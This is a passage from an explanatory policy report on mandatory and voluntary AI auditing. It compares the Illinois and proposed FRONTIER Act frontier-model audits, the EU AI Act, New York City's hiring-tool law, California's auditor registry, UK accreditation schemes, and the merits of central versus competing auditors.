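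The computing test will also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its thresholds every two years and take such advances into account, but it allows them only to raise the thresholds. If a model trained with half as much computing turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

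Both laws focus on catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The audit therefore does not cover a hiring tool that rejects older applicants, however many people it affects. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this focus neglects more common harms, and that employers and hospitals need evidence about how a system works where they use it.

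### What triggers an audit, and how often

In Illinois, the duty to be audited begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later, and recurs every year. Releasing a new model does not trigger another audit. A developer could pass in January and release a much more capable model in March, and no auditor would have to look at that model until the following year. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessment of the new model, which the auditor would check later.

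The yearly audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, because a developer may release several models in a year while its internal controls and lines of responsibility may change little.

The FRONTIER Act would combine scheduled reporting with requirements triggered by events. A very large developer's IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Officials could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. If the IVO learned something that invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. This would be more demanding for the auditor, which would have to follow the company continuously.

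In an unusual response to the shortage of auditors, the bill would require very large developers to hire an IVO one year after the government first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. Developers would therefore not break the law merely because no auditor existed. But a single such IVO would be enough to start the one-year period for all of them, and it might end up with every client in the industry. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there were and whether they could meet demand.

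Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity should attract more auditors, since few firms could afford to insure against a billion-dollar disaster. But it would also give them less reason to be careful, so the government's power to revoke licences would matter more.

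### What the auditor measures against

Illinois requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for any of these subjects.

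The auditor then checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run one test for help with biological weapons before each release, and to have a senior manager review the result. The auditor has to find out whether the test and the review took place, but the law does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether one test is enough. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its models, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing.

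This kind of compliance audit can still catch a company that publishes a safety policy and ignores it, which outsiders have almost no other way to discover. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe any material departures from the law and recommend improvements. But a developer that promises less will find the audit easier to pass. It will also risk fewer penalties, because breaking its own framework is an offence.

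The Illinois General Assembly also told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but the scoping review by Davis and colleagues found that AI auditors mostly lack them. The first auditors will therefore have to decide for themselves what a competent frontier audit includes.

The FRONTIER Act would add an assessment of adequacy for the very large developers, and federal minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could fail this standard, but it may be a weak one. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-ten chance of causing $20 billion in damage could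 pass, because the expected damage would be $2 billion. Forecasts of the benefits would come largely from the developer, and the people who bore the risk might not share in the gains.

### Access, publication and penalties

Illinois gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require them to read material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

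State officials may see little more than the public does. The developer sends them the redacted report, and the version they can get on request is also subject to redactions. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted audit reports, because another section exempts those in the state's possession from public-records requests, but the audit section gives officials no clear right to them. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could demand a very large developer's full assessment and the supporting materials.

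A developer that skips the Illinois audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework or fails to report a serious incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a developer with something to hide might prefer to pay. The publicity of a lawsuit may be a larger deterrent than the penalty.

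Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that refused to hire an auditor for a full year could owe up to $365 million. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours.

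Illinois's emergency management agency can designate federal rules as equivalent to the state's only if, among other conditions, they require outside audits that are at least as strict. A developer could then comply with Illinois law by meeting the designated federal rules, and avoid paying for two similar audits.

### What the EU AI Act leaves to self-assessment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates many more kinds of AI than the American laws, but sends few of them to an outside assessor. The rules depend on the type of system:

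- **AI in products that already need outside approval.** If EU product law requires an independent body to assess a product, as it does for many medical devices, that body also checks the AI requirements.
- **High-risk biometric systems**, such as remote facial recognition and emotion recognition. The provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor.
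- **Other listed high-risk uses**, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. The provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies.

The hiring tool from the first section could therefore enter the EU market with only its developer's assurance that it complies, although regulators could still investigate it later. For biometric systems, the EU requires an outside assessor when a provider has no official standard to follow, whereas American opponents of mandates treat missing standards as a reason to delay them.

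These rules were originally due to apply to the listed uses, including biometrics, from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not require them to get a certificate from an outside body. A voluntary code of practice calls for them to use independent evaluators, with exceptions.

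*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation, verification and compliance.

### New York City's hiring law

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before its use, so there is evidence of how employers responded. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares each group's rate with that of the most favoured group. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though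 it may then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tool. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. An employer can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters make the real decisions, and it doesn't have to publish that conclusion. An outsider therefore cannot tell a violation from a lawful exemption, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

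Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found related problems among the auditors. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers decided for themselves, and auditors' practices varied widely. The mandate had created some demand for audits, but the quality of the audits was uneven.

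The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published a report in December 2025. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency also relied heavily on complaints and had received only two about these tools. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's complaint line, operators misdirected 75% of them. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so a small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

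The 17 cases are potential violations, and neither study measured whether the law reduced bias in hiring. The studies do show how much compliance depends on knowing who is covered. That should be easier to determine in Illinois, because its thresholds leave less room for interpretation and the state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Anyone could use that list to check which companies have not posted an audit report. Employers in New York also risked little from a single violation, since penalties start at no more than $500 and reach $1,500 for repeat violations, although they can accumulate daily.

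### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Large online platforms have complied much more readily with the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks how the company handles illegal content, explains its recommendations, assesses risks to society and meets its other duties. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violations. Most of the first reports appeared in late 2024, and large accountancy practices wrote some of them.

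The auditors found that platforms met many of the individual duties but fell short on others, and they gave several platforms a negative overall opinion. This may sound worse than it is, because under the EU's rules a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with one serious failure can therefore get the same overall opinion as a platform with twenty, and readers have to go through a long report to tell them apart.

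Critics have doubted whether the audits measure the right things. The Act's most important duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to elections or to children's wellbeing, are also its vaguest. Without agreed benchmarks, auditors often relied on definitions and measures that the platforms supplied. Like the Illinois framework audit, such an audit can establish that a company follows its procedures, but not that the procedures work. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the reports were least informative about some of the most contested issues.

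Keller argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that the audits could also make platforms worse. Auditors need records and numbers, so a platform has reason to standardise its decisions about users' speech and to favour whatever it can count. A moderator who spends time on a difficult post may look less efficient than one who follows a script. An AI developer could respond similarly, by concentrating on tests with clear scores and neglecting dangers that are harder to measure.

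The Commission also conducts its own investigations. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading users with blue check marks, keeping an inadequate record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

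## Deciding who may audit: registration, certification, accreditation and designation

New York City's hiring law created work for auditors without making clear who qualified as one. Any scheme, mandatory or voluntary, needs a rule about who may audit. A government can open a register for auditors, rely on certificates for individual auditors, have an accreditor examine auditing firms, or approve each firm itself. These options differ mainly in how much anyone checks auditors before they start work.

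| Route | What someone checks | What it costs an entrant | How soon it can start | What a relying party may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (California) | That the auditor has filed the required information | Paperwork and a yearly fee | Quickly in principle, though California allowed itself until 2029 | The auditor has disclosed who it is and how it works, and the state can strike it off |
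| Certification of individuals (planned in the UK) | A person's knowledge and experience | Training and an assessment | Once a professional body agrees on what auditors must know | The person has the tested skills, but may lack others the job needs |
| Accreditation of firms (UKAS) | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency at a particular activity | Months of preparation and scrutiny, including observed audits | After a standard for the activity exists | The firm is competent at that activity |
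| Designation (EU) | That a firm meets legal requirements for particular types of AI system | Similar evidence to accreditation, plus a government procedure | After the government has set up an authority to run it | The firm's certificates count in law for those types of system |

A scheme can combine these routes. The EU accepts accreditation as evidence when a firm applies for designation, and California's list will show any accreditations an auditor holds.

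### California's registry

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the registration act that Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813. The act requires the Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry on its website by January 1, 2029. From that date, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Designation under SB 813, by contrast, is optional for auditors.

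A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for an AI system to comply with California law. An earlier draft covered only audits required by state law, and according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), no state law required one at the time. The final wording also covers audits that companies buy voluntarily. If a frontier developer hired a firm to check whether the developer follows the safety framework that California makes it publish, the firm would have to register. A laboratory that only measures how well a model writes code probably would not. Many evaluators do both kinds of work, so some will have to register for one contract and not for another.

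To register, an auditor must supply:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts covered audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of itself and its services in up to 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

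The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure, and has 90 days to report any change that makes the published information materially wrong or incomplete. The earlier draft would have required a procedure detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the audits followed best practice, and a list of the types of AI system the auditor was enrolling to audit. A hospital that wants an auditor who understands diagnostic software will therefore learn less from the registry than under the draft.

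The act doesn't require the agency to test applicants or confirm that their methods work. It does require registered auditors to assign staff who together have the skills for the job, so an incompetent audit breaks the law. But the state will usually hear about it only afterwards, if someone complains.

After registration, the agency gives the auditor a number and publishes the auditor's filing on its website. The website must also state prominently that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. The auditor must display its number on all advertising for covered audits.

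Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the website, and an auditor may not stop its employees from reporting or punish them for it. The agency keeps each report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and shares reports with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. It may investigate a complaint but doesn't have to. It also doesn't have to publish complaints, so a buyer could hire an auditor without learning that earlier clients had reported it.

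If an auditor has broken the act, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removal, the auditor must get written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Because unregistered auditors can't sell covered audits, removal could put a specialist firm out of business in California. The act sets no fines, so the agency has few milder penalties. The complaint and removal rules apply only to registered auditors. The Attorney General would presumably have to rely on another law, such as the state's general ban on unlawful business practices, to act against a firm that never registered.

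**Licensed accountants** must register too, but those who follow their profession's own standards automatically satisfy the act's rules on independence and on what an audit report must contain. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

This spares accountants two overlapping sets of rules, and they already hold a licence that can be revoked. However, an accountancy licence is weak evidence that someone can audit AI, and the board will have to judge complaints about work outside its usual field. The agency may also adopt further standards for registered auditors, including competence standards, and accountants appear to be exempt from those too. If California later required AI auditors to pass a technical examination, accountants might not have to take it.

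### The arguments in committee

The committees debated the bill in 2025, when it still had a start date of 2027 and called the process "enrollment". Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Senate committee that many companies would soon have to carry out their first risk assessments and would need help finding an auditor. A registry would list auditors' experience and qualifications in one place. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy pointed out that AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, faced little or no regulation in the United States. It considered the bill's very basic requirements a starting point.

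TechEquity Action, another supporter, cited automated systems for unemployment benefits and health insurance with error rates above 90%, and suggested that independent audits might have caught the errors. These examples support requiring audits more than they support registering auditors. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to commission an audit, so an agency or insurer could still deploy such a system without one.

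The main opponent of AB 1405 was the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies. It objected that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources, and recommended that lawmakers rely on impact assessments. BSA seems to have been objecting mainly to mandatory audits of private companies, which a separate bill would have introduced. AB 1405 supplies some of the conduct rules BSA said were missing. BSA's point about standards is harder to answer, because registering auditors doesn't create a method for them to use.

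A coalition that included the trade association TechNet objected to the whistleblower protection. It argued that federal and state law already protected employees who report wrongdoing, and that a separate rule for AI auditors could confuse them about where to report. The legislature kept the protection.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) responded directly to BSA's concerns. Its staff noted that several auditing firms, including Holistic AI and Babl, had emerged largely because of New York City's law, and that developers' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated as outside audits. As evidence of demand, they cited a 2024 KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91% of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. However, KPMG sells audits, and business leaders who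 favor them in a survey may not buy them.

### Why the UK started with people

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes that assurance firms use (such as a method for bias audits), and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with individuals, mostly because it thought the field was too immature for the other two. Its plans did not include certifying AI products.

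Process certification can be slow and expensive. DSIT cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also adapt and combine their methods for each client, so a certificate for one process might cover only part of an audit. Best practice is still changing, and a firm that improved a certified method might have to get it recertified. DSIT also worried that certifying a process would suggest an expert consensus that doesn't exist.

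Accreditation had a similar problem because an accreditor needs a defined activity and a standard for it, but AI assurance firms sell services ranging from legal advice to technical tests. DSIT thought it would be hard to write general requirements for such a varied group, and found that the available standards were few and narrow.

Individual certification is easier to start because a professional body can test broad knowledge and hold members to a code of ethics while methods are still developing. DSIT considered even this premature, and wanted a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first. It suggested auditing as the first specialism to certify, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

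The plan assumes that people can agree on what makes a good auditor before they agree on what makes a good audit, which DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute suggests will be difficult. Auditors who examine a company's governance need skills in leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deep technical knowledge. Both need to understand regulation, their sector and AI's wider effects on society. Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often have little practical use. One general certificate would probably be too shallow for the technical auditors, and several specialised ones would take longer to create.

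Certified auditors work for firms that want to keep their clients. A certificate shows what an auditor knows, but the firm decides how many days the auditor gets and whether an awkward finding stays in the report. A code of ethics gives the auditor some grounds to refuse the firm's demands, and a professional body can expel members who break the code, but neither helps much if employers don't care whether their auditors are members.

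DSIT announced in September 2025 that it would bring together a consortium to build the AI assurance profession, and the consortium launched in June 2026. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium and describes its membership and plans in *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. The other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

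In its first year, the consortium is supposed to produce:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance professionals need;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process, probably with a professional register;
- a statement of the information that assurance providers need from their clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries;
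- recommendations for turning AI assurance into a recognised profession.

The first year runs until about June 2027. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK also expects auditing to be the first field with its own certification. At its launch, the consortium had members and a work plan, but the profession had no entry requirements. Some members have a commercial stake in the outcome. BSI, for example, sells certification and would benefit from rules that led more companies to buy it.

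When DSIT published its roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation certified competence in AI assurance. PECB, a certification company, says UKAS has since accredited it, on August 18, 2026, to certify individuals who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). An employer can now hire an auditor with an independently supervised qualification, but that qualification covers a company's procedures and is little evidence that the holder can test a model.

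### ISO/IEC 42001 and the firms that certify it

Accreditation of AI certifiers in the UK depends on three standards, which apply to different organisations:

- **ISO/IEC 42001** applies to the company that develops or uses AI. It sets requirements for managing AI, including leadership, risk management, controls and continual improvement.
- **ISO/IEC 17021-1** applies to firms that certify management systems of any kind. It requires them to be competent, impartial and consistent.
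- **ISO/IEC 42006**, published in 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* explains that AI can keep learning and adapting, which creates problems with transparency, data quality and accountability.

According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, UKAS uses the second and third standards to judge a certifier, and the certifier uses the first to judge a company.

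UKAS reviews documents and also watches certifiers' auditors at work. In autumn 2025 it was carrying out these "witnessed assessments" in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to finishing the process, including Schellman, the American firm that also certifies AI agents, and another 12 were working through their applications. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November that BSI had received the first UKAS accreditation. ISOQAR had received its accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has since announced its own. UKAS has ended the pilot and now handles applications routinely.

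The first accreditation came almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023. Later applicants may not wait as long, because UKAS spent part of that time recruiting experts and forming a committee to decide what good AI certification looks like.

Accreditation has produced results sooner than the professional route that DSIT put first. One likely reason is that certifiers have long experience with management systems for quality and information security, and could adapt their existing methods. They didn't need to settle how to measure whether a model is safe, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this.

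A management-system certificate does not show that a product is safe. A developer of software that sorts emergency patients could follow its written risk procedure carefully and still accept an error rate that most doctors would find alarming.

The certificate still has some value. A developer with no procedure is less likely to notice that its software has started to make more mistakes, and an accredited certifier is less likely than an unknown firm to issue a certificate without looking. When BSI announced its accreditation, it raised the prospect of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited audit providers (Association for Advancing Automation, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*). As an accredited certifier, BSI has an obvious interest in steering customers away from cheaper competitors, but nothing stops an unaccredited firm from selling ISO/IEC 42001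 certificates. BSI now also holds accreditation from the American and Dutch national bodies (BSI, 2026). This should help it sell certificates abroad, but all three accreditations are for the same standard, and none extends its checks to product safety.

### How the EU approves a notified body

In the EU, designation decides whether an assessor's certificate has legal effect. The AI Act calls an approved assessor a notified body, because a member state notifies the European Commission and the other member states that it has approved the firm. The procedure has five steps:

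1. **The member state sets up a notifying authority.** European Commission's *Article 28* sets out the rules. The state may have its national accreditation body assess and monitor applicants. The officials who make the final decision must be different from those who assessed the firm, and the authority may not sell assessments or consultancy itself.
2. **The firm applies.** It supplies an accreditation certificate, if it has one, to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Otherwise, as the copy of the Act on SpringLex (2024) shows, it must provide all the documents the authority needs to verify this for itself. A firm that already has approval under other EU product laws can use that paperwork as support.
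3. **The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.** Under the EU AI Act's *Article 30*, the notification uses a list of codes to specify the types of AI system the firm may assess.
4. **The others have time to object.** They get two weeks if the firm has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the states involved and the firm, then decides whether the approval is justified.
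5. **The Commission lists the firm.** It gives each notified body an identification number and, under the European Commission's *Article 35*, publishes what each one may assess.

The fourth step protects the other member states, because a certificate from a notified body in one country allows a product to be sold in all of them. Without it, a country with a careless authority could approve assessors for the whole EU. The codes let buyers see that a firm approved only for emotion recognition has no official standing to assess surgical robots.

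By late 2026 there were probably very few notified bodies under the AI Act, and possibly none. The European Commission acknowledged delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies when it proposed changes to the Act, and it was still planning guidelines on what competences assessors would need. In May 2026, Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, warned in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation could begin only after the EU and its member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. Team-NB's members would rather not go through a second approval, but the Commission's own account supports the complaint about delays.

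The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows firms seeking approval under both the Act and a product law to submit a single application where the product law provides for one. It also allows firms already approved under a product law to assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026.

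The 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for AI in products take effect. Medical-device assessors that want to continue after January will need designation under the AI Act. If many apply late, manufacturers could face a queue just as the rules start to apply. The temporary permission also has a drawback, because a firm with expertise in the mechanics of insulin pumps may have little experience with the software that sets the dose.

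### Admitting auditors before agreed methods exist

BSA's objection in California applies to all four routes. If experts don't agree on how to audit an AI system, a government that authorizes auditors can't be sure what it is authorizing them to do.

Supporters of an early start reply that methods develop through use. The Assembly committee's staff thought flexible rules would give auditors and industry room to work out best practices. New York's experience partly supports this argument. Its law attracted auditing firms, but Groves and colleagues found that the firms' practices varied widely, so a market doesn't necessarily settle on one good method by itself.

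An early start could be more useful if auditors disclosed their methods. The Senate committee quoted a 2024 federal report that recommended auditor certification and urged evaluators without agreed standards to "show their work" so that others could evaluate them too. If 20 auditors published how they test hiring tools, researchers could compare the methods and employers could avoid the worst. California's registry will provide only part of this information, since auditors don't have to describe their procedures in full and can black out trade secrets.

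Without agreed methods, it is also hard to discipline a bad auditor. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool on 50 invented applications and declares it fair. If no standard specifies how many applications are enough, the agency can't easily show that the auditor broke the rule. It could argue that the auditor's staff were incompetent, but it would then need experts to agree on what competent staff would have done. At first, the agency will therefore find it easier to remove auditors from the registry for false filings or conflicts of interest than for poor tests.

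A government that waits for experts to agree also leaves companies that already buy audits unprotected. The EU tied much of its system to official standards, which arrived late, and it then postponed its rules for high-risk AI by more than a year. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits work best against a defined set of expectations, but still regarded California's laws as a first step towards requiring more audits.

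How long to wait before giving auditors official status should depend on what that status allows them to do. A registry that opens too early does limited harm as long as buyers understand how little it checks. A mistake is more serious when an auditor's approval lets a product onto the market, as in the EU, or protects a developer from lawsuits, as in Ball's proposal. In those cases, a government could start with the few kinds of audit that already have a workable method and add others later. The EU's codes make this possible, and UKAS already accredits firms only for specific activities.

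California could tighten its registry in a similar way without a new law, because the agency can adopt further standards of competence as methods improve. It would first have to settle whether accountants are exempt from those standards.

### When a list looks like an endorsement

A registry may mislead buyers even if everything on it is true. A firm with no experience could file its paperwork in California in January 2029 and advertise the next day as a registered AI auditor, with a number from the state. The act requires a statement that registration is not an endorsement on the agency's website but not in advertisements, so a buyer who never visits the website will see only the number.

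Many people will probably see registration as a mark of quality. The Engineering Council reported a survey for BCS in which 75% of respondents said they would trust an IT professional more if the person were on a public register and accountable to a code of conduct. BCS favours professional registration. The question also combined the register with the code, so the result doesn't show how much people would trust a register alone. But people who see a register may well assume that those listed have passed a test and must follow a code.

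The version of AB 1405 before the California Senate Judiciary Committee contained no test of auditors' sophistication or reliability, yet the committee wrote that the bill would help to identify "sophisticated and reliable AI auditors". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill would legitimise the growing market of AI auditors, but a registry that accepts nearly everyone who completes the form would also legitimise bad auditors.

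People make similar mistakes about accreditation. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover how a company manages AI, not the AI systems themselves, but Manufacturing Chemist wrote that ISOQAR's accreditation offered manufacturers independent assurance that their AI systems met recognised governance benchmarks. PECB likewise described its accreditation as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems", although the two qualifications concern management systems.

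BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that DEKRA, a testing company, has obtained accreditation to audit high-risk biometric AI. Accreditation would help DEKRA apply for designation, but the company can't issue certificates under the AI Act until a member state notifies it and the objection period passes. A provider of facial recognition software that hired DEKRA before then could pay for an audit and still have no right to sell in the EU.

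A scheme can prevent some of this confusion by controlling what auditors put in their advertisements. California's agency can make regulations, and could probably require auditors to put the disclaimer next to their registration number. It could also require them to state that no one has tested their competence, which would be more informative to buyers than the phrase "not an endorsement".

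## One central body or several competing ones

A government has to decide how many AI auditors it wants and how many bodies should supervise them. For the auditing, it could test every AI system itself or let dozens of private firms compete for the work. People often merge the two decisions, so a call for "central AI auditing" can mean a public agency that tests models or one that only checks the work of private firms.

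| Arrangement | Example | What the audited company can choose |
|---|---|---|
| One public body audits everyone | Cybersecurity at US nuclear plants | Nothing |
| Many auditors, one overseer | Accounts of US listed companies | Its auditor |
| Many auditors, many overseers | Medical devices in the EU | Its auditor and, indirectly, the country that supervises the auditor |

American AI law is moving towards a system in which several bodies oversee many auditors. California will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) through its Government Operations Agency. Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave that role to three other authorities. Connecticut will select IVOs through its Department of Consumer Protection, and the FRONTIER Act would add a federal licence. An auditor rejected by California could still apply in Connecticut, and might then advertise itself as state-approved.

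### What a single auditor would offer

If one organisation tested every hiring tool by the same method, employers could compare the results directly, but inspectors who apply the same rules can still disagree. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in other industries, cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made the inspections more accurate and consistent. An overseer could require the same training and peer review of several competing auditors, so the need for comparable results is a fairly weak reason to have only one.

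A stronger reason is that a company with one possible auditor cannot shop around for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market. The US government had officially designated these agencies, but that did not keep them strict.

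Car inspections show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones and are less likely to return to a testing station that reports unfavourably on their vehicle. This gives inspectors a commercial reason to be lenient. A single auditor would remove this pressure, but a scheme with several auditors could also remove it by assigning an auditor to each company.

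Expertise is scarce, which also favours a single auditor. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and if ten firms each employed one of them, all ten might do the job badly. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that collecting evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. However, experts can work together without sharing an employer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

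If one central body did all the audits, the public would know whom to blame for approving a dangerous system. When several organisations share the work, each can say that another should have noticed the problem. But a government that runs the only auditor has to investigate its own mistakes, and may be slow to admit them.

### What could go wrong with a single auditor

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a central body can become dependent on the industry it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and supervised it poorly.

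The response to the second crash also shows the value of several overseers. China grounded the plane the next day and European regulators followed a day later, while the FAA at first said it was safe to fly. If every country had left the decision to the FAA, the planes would have stayed in the air longer. Oversight of an AI model sold worldwide could similarly benefit from a second government that is free to disagree with the first.

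China's tests for generative AI show that a government can produce detailed technical rules quickly if it has enough political control over the process. This counters another criticism of central bodies, that they will be slow because governments struggle to hire engineers and take years to change their rules. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes how quickly Chinese authorities turned a 2023 regulation into specific tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, with at least 500 test questions of each kind. Nobody yet knows how these tests affect the quality or cost of the models.

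The Chinese rules also show how one body can impose a single view of risk on everyone. The regulation requires AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", so a developer cannot satisfy it by choosing an auditor with a different idea of harm. Democracies have a milder version of the problem, because a central tester may miss a danger that nobody on its staff thought to measure. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years without comparing error rates between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that NIST started doing so only after outside researchers published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial systems. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

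Having several auditors doesn't guarantee different points of view, however, because firms founded by former colleagues could easily share the same blind spot. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that describes close social ties between evaluators and the staff of frontier AI companies and warns of a "monoculture" in how they think about risk. A government that wants varied opinions has to admit auditors with different backgrounds, such as civil rights lawyers or hospital safety inspectors, and give them enough access to do the work.

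### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose to use competition more fully. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions such as what counts as unfair discrimination. Their solution, which they call a regulatory market, divides the work:

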